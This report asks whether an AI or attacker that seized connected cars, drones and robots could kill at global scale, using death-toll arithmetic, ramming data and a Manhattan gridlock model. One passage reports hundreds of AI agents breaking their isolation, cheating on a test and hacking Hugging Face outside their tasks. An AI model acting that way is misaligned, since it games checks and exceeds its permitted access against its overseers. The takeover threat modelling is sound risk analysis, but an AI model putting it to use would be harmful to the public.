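# Whether hijacked cars, drones and robots could cause more than local mass-casualty damage

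## The question and how to measure the harm

Many cars, drones and robots now run on software that the maker can update or command over the internet. Anyone who takes over that connection can, in principle, command the machines. In some accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might overpower humanity, a hostile AI seizes the cars, drones and robots that people already own and uses them to kill or subdue their owners. Critics reply that cars need roads, that household robots and hobby drones carry no weapons, and that all of them soon run out of power, so an attacker could at most disrupt and terrorise. Both sides can accept that hijacked machines would kill some people, but they disagree about whether the toll could ever exceed what a country can survive.

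In this report, a seized machine is a civilian car, drone or robot under the control of an attacker instead of its owner or operator. A fleet is all the machines that share software or a control service, so one breach can reach many of them.

### Two early warnings

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that a "fleet-wide hack" was one of the biggest concerns for self-driving vehicles. He gave the example of a prank in which somebody orders every autonomous Tesla in the United States to drive to Rhode Island. He said this would be the end of Tesla and would leave a lot of angry people in Rhode Island. But *Musk fears a fleet-wide hack of driverless vehicles* (Highways Magazine, 2017) quotes him calling such a hack his top security concern.

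He had reason to worry. Earlier that year a researcher named Hughes had found flaws in Tesla's servers and, according to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, gained control over the company's entire fleet. From his home in North Carolina, he moved a car in California using Summon, a feature that moves a car with nobody at the wheel. Tesla patched the flaw overnight and paid him $50,000. But as Electrek points out, Tesla's cars could do little on their own at the time, so Hughes had few other driving functions he could use.

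Musk's proposed defences address the second of those quantities. He wanted every car to have a button that no software could override, which would return control to the people inside and cut the link to the servers. The button would not protect pedestrians from an empty car, because nobody would be inside to press it. Electrek reported that in the same talk he also said Tesla encrypted the powertrain and brakes separately, so that an intruder in the car's other systems could not command them.

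The other, broader warning came from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), who set out in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI within about five years. They saw two ways for one attack to hit many robots at once. In the first, a single AI system on a central server directs all the robots, so the attacker needs only the server. In the second, each robot carries its own copy of the same AI, so an input that fools one fools the rest. Similarly, an intrusion that exploits an ordinary software flaw in one machine will usually succeed against every machine with the same code. In the worst case they described, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which are military machines and already armed, leads to large-scale killing of civilians or friendly troops.

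Brundage and colleagues' examples for civilian robots are much smaller: self-driving cars that crash, or a service robot that someone hacks remotely to attack people indoors. They also made one of the critics' best points, which is that anyone planning to attack with a drone carrying a dangerous payload must obtain the payload as well as the drone, and developed countries have fairly effective controls on explosives. But they noted that some robots can operate for long periods, depending on their power source, and that defences against robots are too expensive to install everywhere people gather. They thought drones were easier to regulate because one company, DJI, held about 70 per cent of the consumer market. That concentration also means that a single breach could reach a large part of the world's consumer drones.

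### When the attacker is an AI

Brundage and colleagues considered only human attackers, but in takeover stories the attacker is a misaligned AI. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes misaligned AIs as ones that end up acting egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. Such an AI need not hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the more usual worry is that an AI, whatever its ultimate goal, might seek resources, continued operation and freedom of action because these can help with many goals, and might resist people who stand in the way. They add that this does not hold for every capable AI.

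It is best to assume that such an AI could get hold of a fleet and ask what follows, because otherwise a question about machines becomes one about computer security. An incident in July 2026 makes the assumption more plausible, because hundreds of AI agents coordinated an intrusion that nobody had asked for, which used to seem the least believable part of a takeover. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill and meant each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this lay outside their tasks. They seem to have mainly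 wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had only six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mostly at a single week, and left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. Breaking into a software company to pass a test also falls far short of commanding a nation's cars.

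### Levels of harm

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophic" for very different death tolls. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 experts a five-step scale on which 1 to 99 casualties count as substantial harm, anything up to a million deaths as severe, and more than a million as catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, though the people affected need not die.

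Forecasters mostly define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of public forecasts as of September 2023, defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10 per cent within five years. It uses "near extinction" only for losses of at least 95 per cent within 25 years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that used the same 10 per cent, five-year threshold for catastrophe.

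The forecasters' threshold, a tenth of humanity, fits the claim being tested better than the experts' scale does, because the claim concerns humanity rather than one country. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that threshold is 820 million deaths. A hijacking that killed two million people would be catastrophic on the experts' scale but would fall short of the forecasters' threshold by a factor of about 400.

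| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Local mass-casualty damage | Tens to thousands of deaths in one or several places, after which the country still functions |
| National disaster | From tens of thousands of deaths to many millions, with at least one country struggling to function |
| Global catastrophe | At least a tenth of humanity dead, about 820 million people |
| Extinction | No living humans |
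| Takeover without mass death | AI systems control humanity's future, people cannot reverse it, and most people are alive |

The second row covers a wide range of harm, and where it begins and ends is a matter of judgement. The gap between the third and fourth rows is easier to underestimate. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that a claim of extinction needs a separate argument explaining why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail, which evidence of terrible damage does not provide.

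The last row differs from the others because it does not depend on deaths. An AI could permanently take away all of a population's influence over its future while leaving that population large and healthy. It could also kill a great many people without gaining control over the survivors, who might then rebuild.

Greenblatt thinks that an AI takeover could kill most people or almost no one. Weaker AIs might kill more people because they would find it harder to make sure of victory otherwise, but an AI that still needs human allies has a reason to hold back. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One commenter, who doubted that AIs would care even slightly about human survival, gave much gloomier odds.

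Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from the AIs' later industrial expansion, as they cover the planet with industry, at 15 per cent. He puts the chance of extinction from the struggle for power itself at 5 per cent, excluding cases where the expansion would kill everyone anyway. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the danger of extinction comes after the AI has won, when it no longer needs hijacked vehicles. But by his estimates the struggle would still kill about a quarter of people in expectation, well above the threshold for a global catastrophe. The only example he gives of a cause of these deaths is a pandemic.

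### The arithmetic of deaths

A simple product keeps claims about seized machines honest:

**D = N × a × k**

D is the number of deaths, N is the number of machines seized, and a is the share of those machines able to act against people. A parked car with a flat battery, for example, counts towards N but not towards a. Together, N and a describe the attacker's reach. The machine's lethality, k, is the average number of deaths that one acting machine causes before somebody stops it or it is spent.

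For a global catastrophe D must come to about 820 million. That fixes k once N and a are known.

| Machines seized (N) | Share able to act (a) | Deaths needed per acting machine (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 8,200 |
| 10 million | 50% | 164 |
| 100 million | 10% | 82 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 1.6 |

Only the last row has a k that one might expect of an ordinary car, and it requires a billion machines. Brundage and colleagues collected figures that show how far off this was when they wrote. People around the world bought about 5.4 million household robots and 41,000 professional service robots in 2015, and Americans had registered some 670,000 drones by 2017. An attacker who seized all of these machines and got them all to act would have needed each to kill about 134 people. Many of the robots were simple floor cleaners. Fleets have grown since, and cars are more numerous and more dangerous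 than these robots, so the old figures can't show how far off such an attack is today.

The requirements are modest at the low end of the scale. If attackers seized 100,000 cars and 3 per cent of them each killed one person, 3,000 people would die, matching a published estimate for a mass car hack. A global catastrophe would kill about 270,000 times as many people.

The limit on k is endurance, meaning how long a seized machine can keep working without human help or against human resistance. The number of people a machine kills is its daily rate multiplied by the number of days it works. Suppose that ten million machines can act and that each kills one person a day, which is already a high rate for a delivery robot. To kill 820 million people, they would have to continue for 82 days despite flat batteries, blocked roads, breakdowns and resistance from people who had noticed the attack on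 the first morning.

That last obstacle shows where the formula overstates the harm. It treats the three factors as independent, but they aren't. An attack that uses a very large N all at once warns everybody, and people then go indoors and disconnect whatever they can, which lowers both a and k. The formula can also understate the harm, because k is easiest to estimate for direct deaths, such as people hit by a car, and so may leave out indirect ones, such as patients whose ambulance never came. Anyone who thinks that indirect deaths would dominate can add them to k, but then has to explain how one stalled car could cause 80 deaths.

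### Four uses for a seized fleet

Mass killing is the use that the formula measures directly, and it is the one on which the dramatic versions of the story depend.

An attacker might want disruption instead. In Musk's prank, cars fill up a small state and nobody dies. A real attack of this kind would cause deaths, but its main effect would be blocked roads, stranded workers and emergency services that cannot move. Disruption is most useful to a takeover as a sudden opening strike that confuses or disables the defenders while something else does the decisive harm. Its harm should then be measured by how much time the confusion gives the attacker and what the attacker has ready to use in that time, rather than by the number of deaths.

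Attacks on chosen people or sites need few machines. In one of the fictional scenarios by Brundage and colleagues, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins a ministry's own robots, waits until it recognises the finance minister, and kills only her. Nobody suspects it because it is the same model as the others. The attacker buys the robot for cash and hacks nothing. Whether a handful of such killings could help an AI gain power depends on how quickly institutions replace the people they lose, which D does not measure.

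The remaining use comes after the fighting, when an AI that had gained control and kept people alive might want machines to guard them, or to dig, carry and repair. In some published takeover scenarios, robots do this work. A low k is not a disadvantage in this role. Endurance matters more than in any of the other roles, because a guard or a miner has to work for years, and because the people who charge a seized machine and supply its spare parts have leverage over whoever commands it. The AI would therefore have good reason to replace its stolen fleet with machines built for fighting or for its own industry as soon as it could make them.

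## A published estimate of deaths from hacked cars

*Kill Switch*, published in July 2019 by the California advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, estimates that a mass car hack would kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group worked for five months with engineers and technologists from the car industry, who stayed anonymous because they could have lost their jobs. The estimate is seven years old and supported a campaign, but the group published its calculation, so anyone can redo it with other numbers.

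The scenario involves ordinary cars driven by people. Hacking into millions of cars at once is probably not feasible, so the attacker spends weeks or months spreading dormant code through them. The code activates at 4 p.m. Pacific time on a weekday, when evening traffic in all four time zones of the mainland United States roughly overlaps. It disables the brakes and airbags, and the cars crash.

### From 19 million cars to 3,000 deaths

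Consumer Watchdog put the number of vehicles on American roads at that peak at about 19 million, or 7 per cent of the national fleet. It assumed that the code reaches 80 per cent of the vulnerable cars, and that 80 per cent of the infected cars on the road crash. For deaths it used a ratio from ordinary American traffic, one death per 200 accidents or so. The product gives the expected deaths per vulnerable car:

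**0.07 × 0.80 × 0.80 × (1 ÷ 200) = 0.000224**

That is one death for about every 4,500 vulnerable cars, including the parked ones. In the formula D = N × a × k, D is the number of deaths, N is the number of infected cars, and a is the share of them on the road, 7 per cent. The last term, k, is the number of deaths per infected car in motion, which is 0.80 ÷ 200, or 0.004. That equals one death for every 250 such cars.

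The group thought this rate too low. Accident statistics describe drivers who are trying not to crash, whereas an attacker could turn off the airbags and make the cars do as much damage as possible. Thousands of simultaneous crashes could also overwhelm the emergency services, and more of the injured would die. The group therefore considered it reasonable to assume that the rate could reach one death per 1,000 affected vehicles. A leading carmaker sells about 3 million cars a year in the United States, so at that rate a hack of one model year would kill about 3,000 people.

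### Weak points in the sum

Most of the 3,000 deaths come from raising the death rate to one per 1,000 cars. At the calculated rate, 3 million cars would cause only about 670 deaths. Consumer Watchdog gave reasons for the other 2,330 but no calculation. Under its own assumptions, about 134,000 of the 3 million cars crash, so 3,000 deaths means one death in every 45 crashes instead of one in 200. That rate is conceivable for cars without brakes or airbags, although rush-hour traffic is often slow and many drivers could still steer. The estimate multiplies the calculated rate by about 4.5 but doesn't show that this is the right multiplier, which might be 2 or 20.

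The estimate also has a small counting flaw, because it applies a ratio of deaths per accident to a count of crashed cars, and one accident often involves two cars. This hardly matters for a single model year, because the other car would usually be uninfected. But if the code had reached the whole national fleet, most two-car accidents would involve two infected cars and be counted twice. The true toll could then be little more than half the calculated one.

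An infection rate of 80 per cent also looks high, since the code would have to sit in millions of cars for weeks without any carmaker or security researcher noticing it. The estimate is a product of several factors, so an error in any of them changes the death toll in proportion. With an infection rate of 8 per cent, the toll would be a tenth as large.

The industry's reply did not address the arithmetic. In *Report Warns Of Possible Mass Casualties From Automotive Cyberattacks*, Lawrence (2019) quoted a spokeswoman for the carmakers' trade group, who suggested that Consumer Watchdog was seeking attention just before the August security conferences in Las Vegas. Consumer Watchdog did have an interest in a frightening number, because it wanted every car to have a 50-cent switch that would let the driver cut the internet connection. That interest is a reason to check the number, which is easy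 to do, rather than dismiss it.

The engineers also called a damaging hack of American vehicles inevitable without better security, but events so far have not supported that prediction. CTech's *The automotive industry will eventually wake up to cyber attacks* (2026) describes a security firm's review of 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025 involving cars and related services. Ransomware accounted for 44 per cent, and the firm saw no mass crisis for consumers. Consumer Watchdog had already given a reason: most hackers want money, and crashing cars doesn't earn any. It expected a mass attack only from terrorists or hostile states. A hostile AI would have motives closer to theirs than to a thief's, so the lack of a mass attack so far is weak evidence about what such an AI would do.

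### Scaling the estimate to the world

If 19 million vehicles are 7 per cent of the American fleet, the whole fleet is about 271 million. Hedges & Company's *How Many Cars Are There In The World?* (2026) puts the world fleet at 1.699 billion cars, vans and trucks, excluding motorcycles. Mercer, in *it only takes one number*, cites a similar total of 1.6 billion from the data company S&P Global Mobility. The table applies both death rates to increasingly large fleets.

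| Cars exposed to the attack | Deaths at 1 per 4,500 | Deaths at 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model year of one carmaker (3 million) | 670 | 3,000 |
| All connected cars in the US in 2019 (50 million) | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| All vehicles in the US (271 million) | 61,000 | 271,000 |
| All vehicles in the world (1.7 billion) | 380,000 | 1.7 million |

The first row is local mass-casualty damage. The third is a national disaster, so hacked cars could in theory do more than local harm if one attacker reached every make at once. Even the last row is far smaller than a global catastrophe. Killing 820 million people would require about one death for every two vehicles in the world. That is about 480 times the rate Consumer Watchdog assumed and more than 2,000 times the rate it calculated.

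The figure in the last row is also too high, for two reasons. First, many of the world's vehicles have no connection that an attacker could use. About 20 per cent of American cars had one in 2019, and although the share has grown since, old cars stay on the road for decades. Second, it is never rush hour everywhere at once. An attack at a single moment would miss the half of the world's drivers who are asleep or at work, and an attack that followed rush hour around the globe would give most countries several hours' warning.

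The death toll from such a hack is also limited, because the people killed are mostly those in and around moving cars, and a wrecked car can't kill anyone else. If an attacker could hack any vehicle in the world, and 7 per cent of them were on the road and 80 per cent of those were infected, the attacker would control about 95 million cars. If each one killed two people, which is 500 times the calculated k, the toll would be 190 million, less than a quarter of the threshold.

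The vehicles are also concentrated away from most of the world's people. Hedges & Company estimates that half of them are in Europe and North America, which have only about 1.3 billion people. Asia and Oceania together have 129 vehicles per thousand people, compared with 720 in North America. To cause 820 million deaths in Europe and North America alone, an attacker would have to kill about six in ten people there.

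### Reach without much movement

Consumer Watchdog did not expect one attack to hit every make, because hardware and software differ enough between carmakers that an attack on one would probably fail on the rest. No carmaker had as much as a fifth of the American market, so if an attack hit only one carmaker's vehicles, the American toll would be at most about a fifth of the figures in the table, or 12,000 to 54,000 deaths. But carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers and build on the same free software, so one attack could work on several makes. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles of various models. An AI could also develop attacks on many carmakers' vehicles in parallel, which a small team of people could not.

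The quickest way to hijack a whole fleet is through the carmaker's servers. The computer scientist Justin Cappos told an industry audience that anyone who gets into the server that sends out updates can put any update into any connected car it serves (The Drive, *Top OTA Expert Shows How State Actors Hack into Your Car*, 2019).

Hughes's discovery in 2017 is the best public evidence that someone can gain remote access to a carmaker's whole fleet. According to Electrek, he combined several small flaws to reach Mothership, Tesla's server for remote commands, and then found another that let him pose as any car in the fleet. He could locate a car and send it commands.

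But Hughes showed only a small movement, because Summon could roll a car just a few dozen feet forwards or backwards. In the formula, N was the number of Teslas on the road and k was close to zero. Teslas can do far more on their own now, so the same breach would matter more.

Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee that nobody has ever taken control of the company's cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control*. He added that nobody outside the car can reach the layer that holds the driving controls. Electrek counters with Hughes's demonstration and a 2016 case in which researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, operated the brakes of a Model S from 12 miles away. Hughes and the Keen researchers were friendly hackers who told Tesla what they had found, and Electrek knows of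 no evidence that anybody has taken over a Tesla with bad intentions.

In other cases too, researchers have usually shown control of steering or brakes on one car at a time, while the incidents that affected many vehicles mostly stopped them from moving. Risk & Insurance's *Cyberattacks On Outside Suppliers Threaten Automakers With Millions In Liability* (2026) describes a March 2026 attack on an American company that supplies breathalysers. Some drivers have to pass a breath test before the engine will start, and the attack left up to 150,000 of them unable to use their cars, even though the attackers never broke into a car.

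Officials take the more violent possibility seriously. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a security assessment by the European Union's member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. National experts scored 107 risks and gave 14 of them the highest combination any received, "critical" impact with "medium" likelihood. In two of these 14, a hostile country forces a carmaker or major supplier to plant hidden controls so that it can physically manipulate a fleet. In another, a hostile country alters self-driving software during training so that cars abroad can be used as weapons at a chosen moment or on command. The group calls the forced use of a supplier's access to vehicle controls a "black swan", an event that is not highly likely but would be devastating.

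It also points to a gap in European rules, which require secure updates but leave the carmaker to verify what an update contains. If an attacker is already inside the carmaker's systems, a malicious update sent from the carmaker's servers with valid credentials may look like any other.

The EU assessment mentions loss of life and significant material damage but does not estimate the number of deaths. *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, by Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues, gives more precise results for much smaller events. They simulated a chain collision caused by an attacker making a car brake suddenly, and sorted the results into four classes of injury. Two of the seven cases fell into the most severe class. They also simulated the remote disabling of vehicles on a stretch of the M25, the motorway around London, and false messages to automated cars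 about speed limits and closed lanes. Their method could provide a better value for k than a ratio from ordinary accidents, but they did not use it to estimate a national death toll. Neither work replaces the 2019 national estimate, though newer ones may exist.

### Empty cars and crowds

The cars in Kill Switch have people inside, and each can crash only once. An attacker could aim an empty self-driving car at pedestrians, who have no seat belts or crumple zones to protect them, and could use it again if it still ran after the first impact. The argument that hijacked cars could kill on a global scale is therefore much stronger for empty self-driving cars than for rush-hour crashes.

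The attack in Nice shows how many people one vehicle can kill. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a 19-ton truck at full speed into a crowd gathered on the seafront for Bastille Day. According to CKPG Today's *8 in France convicted of roles in Bastille Day truck attack*, he killed 86 people and injured 450 in 4 minutes and 17 seconds. That is about 20 deaths a minute, and it gives a k more than 20,000 times the one in Consumer Watchdog's calculation. He covered about two kilometres of the promenade before police shot him dead, International Business Times reports, but police could not stop an empty truck by shooting a driver.

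If every hijacked vehicle killed as many people as the truck attack in Nice, 9.5 million of them would be enough for a global catastrophe. That is one in every 180 vehicles in the world, and hijacking that many no longer sounds infeasible.

The rarity of vehicle rammings so far doesn't show that attacks with hacked cars would be rare. In *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) ask why drivers have not copied one another as airline hijackers did around 1970, and suggest that the danger to the attacker may be part of the answer. Of the 350 attackers in their database, 96 (about 27 per cent) died, and others could expect long prison sentences. Someone commanding empty cars faces neither risk and doesn't have to recruit anybody, so the supply of willing drivers would no longer limit the number of attacks.

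Even so, the 86 deaths in Nice are a poor guide to what the average vehicle would do. Jenkins and Butterworth counted 270 ramming attacks on the public worldwide from 2013 to 2025, which killed 480 people, or 1.8 per attack. Without Nice, the average is about 1.5. The drivers could see, steer and change course, so their attacks are a fair stand-in for a well-guided empty car. Deaths per attack varied greatly with location in the richer countries that Jenkins and Butterworth studied most closely.

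| Place of attack | Attacks | Deaths per attack | Attacks needed for 820 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian streets | 14 | 4.6 | 180 million |
| Public gatherings | 32 | 4.0 | 205 million |
| Ordinary streets | 59 | 0.8 | about 1 billion |
| Outside public buildings | 42 | 0.1 | about 8 billion |

The last column is simple division and assumes that there are always enough people to hit. That assumption fails for the top rows of the table, because their high figures depend on crowds. If a truck needs 2,000 people packed together in the open to kill 86 of them, 9.5 million trucks would need 19 billion people, more than twice the world's population. Most vehicles would be on ordinary streets, and most are much lighter than a 19-ton truck. Jenkins and Butterworth found that vehicle attacks do far more harm when the vehicle is large, moving fast and in a crowded space.

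A fairer estimate uses the figure for ordinary streets, which is 0.8 deaths per car. If an attacker seized ten million self-driving cars and each killed that many people before anyone could react, eight million people would die. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, and it is the most damaging direct attack with cars that the evidence comes close to supporting, but it is still only about a hundredth of the deaths in a global catastrophe. The estimate is also probably too high, because human attackers chose times and streets where there were people to hit, while some of the hijacked cars would be in places with nobody nearby, such as empty suburbs.

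### Why victims become harder to reach

All the figures for rammings come from attacks that surprised their victims. A mass attack would surprise people only for the first few minutes, because casualties on one street would warn people on the next.

The defences against vehicle attacks are simple. DW's *French terror trial* (2022) describes how Patrick Prigent, an off-duty police officer, survived the truck attack in Nice because he was standing under a pergola too low for the truck, with palm trees blocking another side. Jenkins and Butterworth report that in Los Angeles in 2018, two men got behind a light pole to escape a driver who was trying to run them over. They also find that keeping vehicles away from places where large crowds gather is effective. Most people are within a minute's walk of a building with stairs, which is safer than a light pole because a car can break through a shop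 window but can't reach the second floor.

Crashes also limit the attack, because cars that have hit walls, trees or each other block the streets for the cars behind them. People can block more streets by parking buses across junctions, and they can disable a parked car with hand tools if they get to it before it moves.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the cars kill D₁ people on the first day and that each day's toll is a fixed fraction r of the day before. Over time the total approaches

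**D = D₁ ÷ (1 − r)**

If the daily death toll halves each day, the total is only twice the first day's toll. If it falls by 10 per cent a day, the total is ten times the first day's toll, so eight million deaths on the first day lead to 80 million overall. For the total to reach 820 million, the daily toll must fall by less than 1 per cent a day, and the attack must go on for months. People would have to keep walking in the open nearly as often, despite knowing that hijacked cars were killing pedestrians.

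People can't stay indoors forever, though, and a patient attacker could hold most of the cars back until hunger or thirst drives people out. That would slow the decline, but defenders would have days to build barriers and wreck idle cars, and the cars would still need fuel or charge. The attacker would also lose the surprise that makes the first minutes so deadly.

A mass hack could also contribute to deaths by leaving lorries idle because people were afraid to start them. Consumer Watchdog thought it could take months after such a hack to make sure that hundreds of millions of connected cars were safe, and that the country's ability to move food and other necessities would suffer badly in the meantime. It did not estimate how many deaths might follow.

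## Gridlock in Manhattan as a model of disruption

Hijacked cars can do harm without hitting anybody. If enough of them stop, they can block ambulances, fire engines and lorries carrying food. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, worked out how many stopped cars it would take to shut down Manhattan. They ignored how an attacker would get into the cars, because several kinds of attack end with the car stopped. For example, the attacker may disable the car, or its safety software may detect the intrusion and stop it.

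### How stopped cars close a road

The researchers first simulated a three-lane road that loops back on itself, which keeps the number of cars constant. Each simulated driver speeds up towards a preferred speed, brakes according to the gap to the car in front, and changes lane if that helps them and neighbouring drivers keep to their preferred speeds. Before any hack, the simulation reproduced the familiar pattern of traffic flow rising as a road fills up and then falling as it becomes crowded. After 100 seconds of simulated driving, the researchers picked cars at random and stopped them abruptly. They tested traffic densities from 1 to 150 cars per kilometre of lane and varied the share of cars stopped from none to all.

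Traffic kept moving in about 15 per cent of the runs, at roughly 400 cars an hour in each lane, and stopped completely in the other 85 per cent. The 85 per cent is not a forecast, because it depends on the choice of cases, which included some where every car stops. The more important result is that hardly any runs fell between slow traffic and none, which suggests that the road closes suddenly rather than gradually.

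Stopped cars can halt traffic by clogging or by percolation. In clogging, which happens after an ordinary breakdown, drivers slow down to squeeze past the stopped car, a queue builds up behind them, and the flow gradually drops. Clogging gets worse with more moving cars. In percolation, the stopped cars happen to line up across every lane, too close together for other cars to weave between them, and the road closes at once, however many cars are still moving. In the simulations, the flow depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre and hardly at all on the total number of cars, which points to percolation.

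If percolation is the cause, geometry alone gives the chance that a road closes. Vivek and colleagues write it as one expression, which is easier to follow in two steps:

**q = (s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L)**

**P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ − 1)]^(n^ℓ), where n = L × ρ**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Chance that stopped cars close the whole road |
| L | Length of the road |
| ℓ | Number of lanes |
| ρ | Stopped cars per kilometre in each lane |
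| n | Stopped cars in each lane of this road |
| s | Smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that lets a third car pass between them |
| q | Chance that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are closer than s |

The researchers set s at 14 metres, twice the space one car takes up in dense traffic. The road closes when a row of stopped cars, one in each lane, has every neighbouring pair closer than s. The chance that a given row does this is q^(ℓ − 1), with one factor of q for each pair of neighbouring lanes. There are n^ℓ ways to pick one stopped car from each lane, and the road stays open only if all of these rows leave a gap.

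On a road 1 km long with 6 stopped cars in each lane, s ÷ L is 0.014 and q is about 0.028. With two lanes, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs made up of one car from each lane. The chance that every pair leaves a gap is 0.972³⁶, or 36 per cent, so the road closes with a probability of 64 per cent. With three lanes, there are 216 rows of one car from each lane, but each row blocks the road with a probability of only 0.028 × 0.028, or about 0.0008, so the chance of closure falls to 15 per cent. Six cars per kilometre is less than a twentieth of what a lane holds bumper to bumper.

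The same formula gives the following chances for other 1 km roads:

| Stopped cars per km per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| 20 | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

The formula fitted the simulations almost perfectly, even though it treats the rows as independent and each stopped car actually belongs to many rows. Simulated drivers might space themselves differently from real ones, so the researchers also tested the formula on NGSIM, a set of recordings of real American traffic funded by the US Department of Transportation. They marked random cars in the recordings as stopped and checked how often these would have closed the road, and the formula fitted just as well. This is good evidence for the geometry, but it doesn't show how drivers would behave after a hack, because nobody has recorded one.

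### From one road to the whole city

They took Manhattan's street map from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and used the formula to calculate each road's chance of closing. They then closed roads at random according to these chances and checked which intersections a car could still reach from which others.

With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off from the rest. At about 13, the network split into pieces of similar size, and no large network of usable roads connected the city. Above 20, almost every road was closed. Below 10, a driver could reach nearly all hospitals and fire stations from anywhere. Access fell sharply once the network broke up, and above about 30, only intersections that had a hospital still had access to one.

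The threshold of 13 is about a tenth of the cars that Manhattan's roads can hold, or about 30 per cent of the cars on them in medium traffic. Fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars left more than 95 per cent of the roads open. But in one random run, 2,500 stopped cars spread over the whole island happened to close more than 70 per cent of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors had each made about 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculated that stopping every vehicle from one of these makers at rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of breaking up the street network, and that stopping every vehicle from two of them would have a more than 95 per cent chance. The result for a single maker holds only if the streets are very full. A tenth of the cars comes to 13 per kilometre per lane only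 if there are 130 altogether, and traffic is bumper to bumper at 143. The result also assumes that every car from that maker has a connection the attacker can use, which was far from true in 2019.

One proposed defence is to split the cars' communications into separate networks. If a city had 20 of these, each serving 5 per cent of its connected cars, a breach of one would have a less than 10 per cent chance of breaking the street network into disconnected parts. This would work well against a small group of hackers but less well against an AI that could attack many networks in parallel.

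### What the model leaves out

The city calculation describes the first minutes and assumes that nobody moves the stopped cars. In reality, drivers would push cars aside, fire engines would shove them out of the way, and tow trucks would start on the worst places. On a two-lane road 1 km long with 13 stopped cars in each lane, the formula implies about five blocking pairs on average. Moving one car from each pair reopens the road, so crews would need to move only about five of the 26 cars.

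The sharp threshold helps defenders too. If 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane break up the city's road network and 10 leave it mostly connected, then clearing less than a quarter of the cars would restore most of the network. Locked wheels and missing drivers would slow the work, and tow trucks would have to get through the blocked streets, so it might take days, but there is no obvious reason for it to take months.

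The model covers only travel by car. People can walk past any of these blockages, bicycles and motorcycles can usually get by, and the subway doesn't use the streets. Paramedics could reach many patients on foot, though more slowly and with less equipment.

The formula exaggerates the damage on one-lane roads. It gives them a 100 per cent chance of closure as soon as ρ is above zero, even if a road is so short that it probably has no stopped car on it. This is why the city results show a small jump at the start.

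Other omissions make the damage look too small. The researchers left out cars that stop inside an intersection, and justified this with a calculation for a 1 km road with 15 stopped cars per kilometre per lane. Such a road is almost certain to close anyway, so a little extra length hardly matters, but many blocks in Manhattan are much shorter. For a 100-metre, two-lane block at the threshold density, adding a 20-metre intersection raises the chance of closure from 40 to 45 per cent. The model also places the stopped cars at random, whereas an attacker who could choose where they stop would need fewer. Traffic also starts to clog well before percolation. In the researchers' more detailed simulation on a grid like Manhattan's, it slowed at densities below the threshold and stopped completely at the threshold.

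### Real stalls of driverless taxis

New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at the same time, so ordinary traffic provides no test of the threshold. Stalls of driverless taxis come closer to testing it, although none so far has been an attack.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis there. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But towards evening the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at the intersections.

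Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

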